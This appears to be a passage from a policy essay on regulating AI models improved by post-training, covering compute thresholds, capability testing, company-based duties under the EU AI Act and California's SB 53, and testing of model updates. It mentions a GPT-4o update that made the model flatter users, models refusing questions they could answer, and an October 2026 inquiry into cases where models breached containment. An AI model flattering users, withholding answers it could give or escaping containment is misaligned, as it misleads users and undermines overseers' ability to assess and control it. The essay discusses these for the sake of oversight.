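A law that counted this compute would have to set a limit per answer, per customer or per year. Only the company running the model has the records, and if people have downloaded the model, nobody has complete records. A regulator couldn't know the total before release, when a threshold is most useful.

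Run-time compute is more useful as a test condition. An evaluator who caps R1's answers at V3's usual length will underestimate R1, so a rule could require tests at the largest run-time budget a determined user could afford. This would make each test more expensive but wouldn't need a new reporting system.

### Testing the model directly

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The AI Act already does this in principle, because Article 51 classifies a model by its capabilities and uses compute only as grounds for presuming them. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold, and that both should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks.

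Under the guidelines, the Commission still has to specify the tests through delegated acts. Until it does, a provider has to notify the Commission only when a model passes the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the category. In November 2026 the scientific panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and on biological, chemical and cyber risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

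Capability gains between models on the same base are the strongest argument for capability triggers, because tests can separate V3 from R1 where compute totals can't. But the same comparisons show that test results can easily mislead. Formatting marks around GPT-4's code and an unsuitable prompt for a base model each lowered scores by tens of points. A legal test would need to fix the prompts, tools, number of attempts and answer length, and account for models that refuse questions they could answer. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would also have a reason not to get the best performance out of its model.

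This is the most expensive option to administer. Tests of hacking or virology skills need specialists, private questions and repeated attempts. Testing all of the thousands of open models would be wasteful, so regulators would still need a cheap way to choose which ones to test, and compute is the obvious candidate. They could also consider other signs, such as a model's score on a few public benchmarks or whether its developer trained it on the answers of a model already in the category.

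### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose placing duties on companies instead of models. A large developer would qualify based on a feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Its duties would cover everything it builds, including models it uses only internally.

Capability gains among models built on the same base weaken the case for a trigger based on company spending less than they weaken the other ideas. Money spent on post-training counts towards the trigger just as money spent on pretraining does, so it doesn't matter whether a company produced a new version by pretraining or by reinforcement learning, or whether that version is the same model as the last one. California and New York have partly adopted this idea by putting their heaviest duties on large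 developers, but a company's size matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Thresholds for spending or revenue would miss a small company that uses post-training or distillation to build on someone else's expensive base. Two PhD students could have made s1, for example. Regulating large developers would cover most of the risk that new dangerous abilities are discovered, because long reinforcement learning runs are expensive, but much less of the risk that those abilities then spread.

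A rule based on revenue would be fairly cheap to administer, since companies already report revenue to auditors. Spending on AI research is harder to define, especially for a large company that uses the same chips for research and for customers, or one that divides the work among subsidiaries.

### When a covered model changes

Once a provider's model is in the EU's systemic-risk category, a post-training update doesn't need to pass any compute test. The guidelines require the provider to keep assessing risk throughout the model's lifecycle, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. They don't set an update size that always requires a new evaluation. Releasing a version with much stronger reasoning ought to count as a key decision, but a provider could argue that a smaller monthly update does not.

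California's SB 53 leaves more to the company. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This rule is flexible, but two companies could treat the same kind of update differently.

The FLOP added by an update and the company's description of it are both unreliable guides to how much the update matters. DeepSeek's first update to V3 raised the model's AIME score by 20 points. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, though it had expected the update to be subtle.

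A workable rule would require two levels of testing. Before every release, the developer would run a short, fixed set of automated tests on the old and new versions, using the same prompts and answer limits for both. A full evaluation would follow if any risk-related score rose by more than an agreed amount, if the developer had run reinforcement learning in a risk-related area, or if a set time had passed. The time limit matters because users find better prompts and tools even for a model that hasn't changed. The short tests would take little effort, but they would miss anything nobody had thought to test for, as OpenAI's release tests missed the flattery.

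Incident reports can catch some of what tests miss. After a special meeting of the scientific panel in October 2026, the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case where their models had breached containment, and what they had changed in their risk assessments as a result. A company has to answer such a request regardless of which base the model came from or how little compute the latest version took. But these questions come only after something has gone wrong, and nobody can answer them for a copy that someone has downloaded and post-trained elsewhere.
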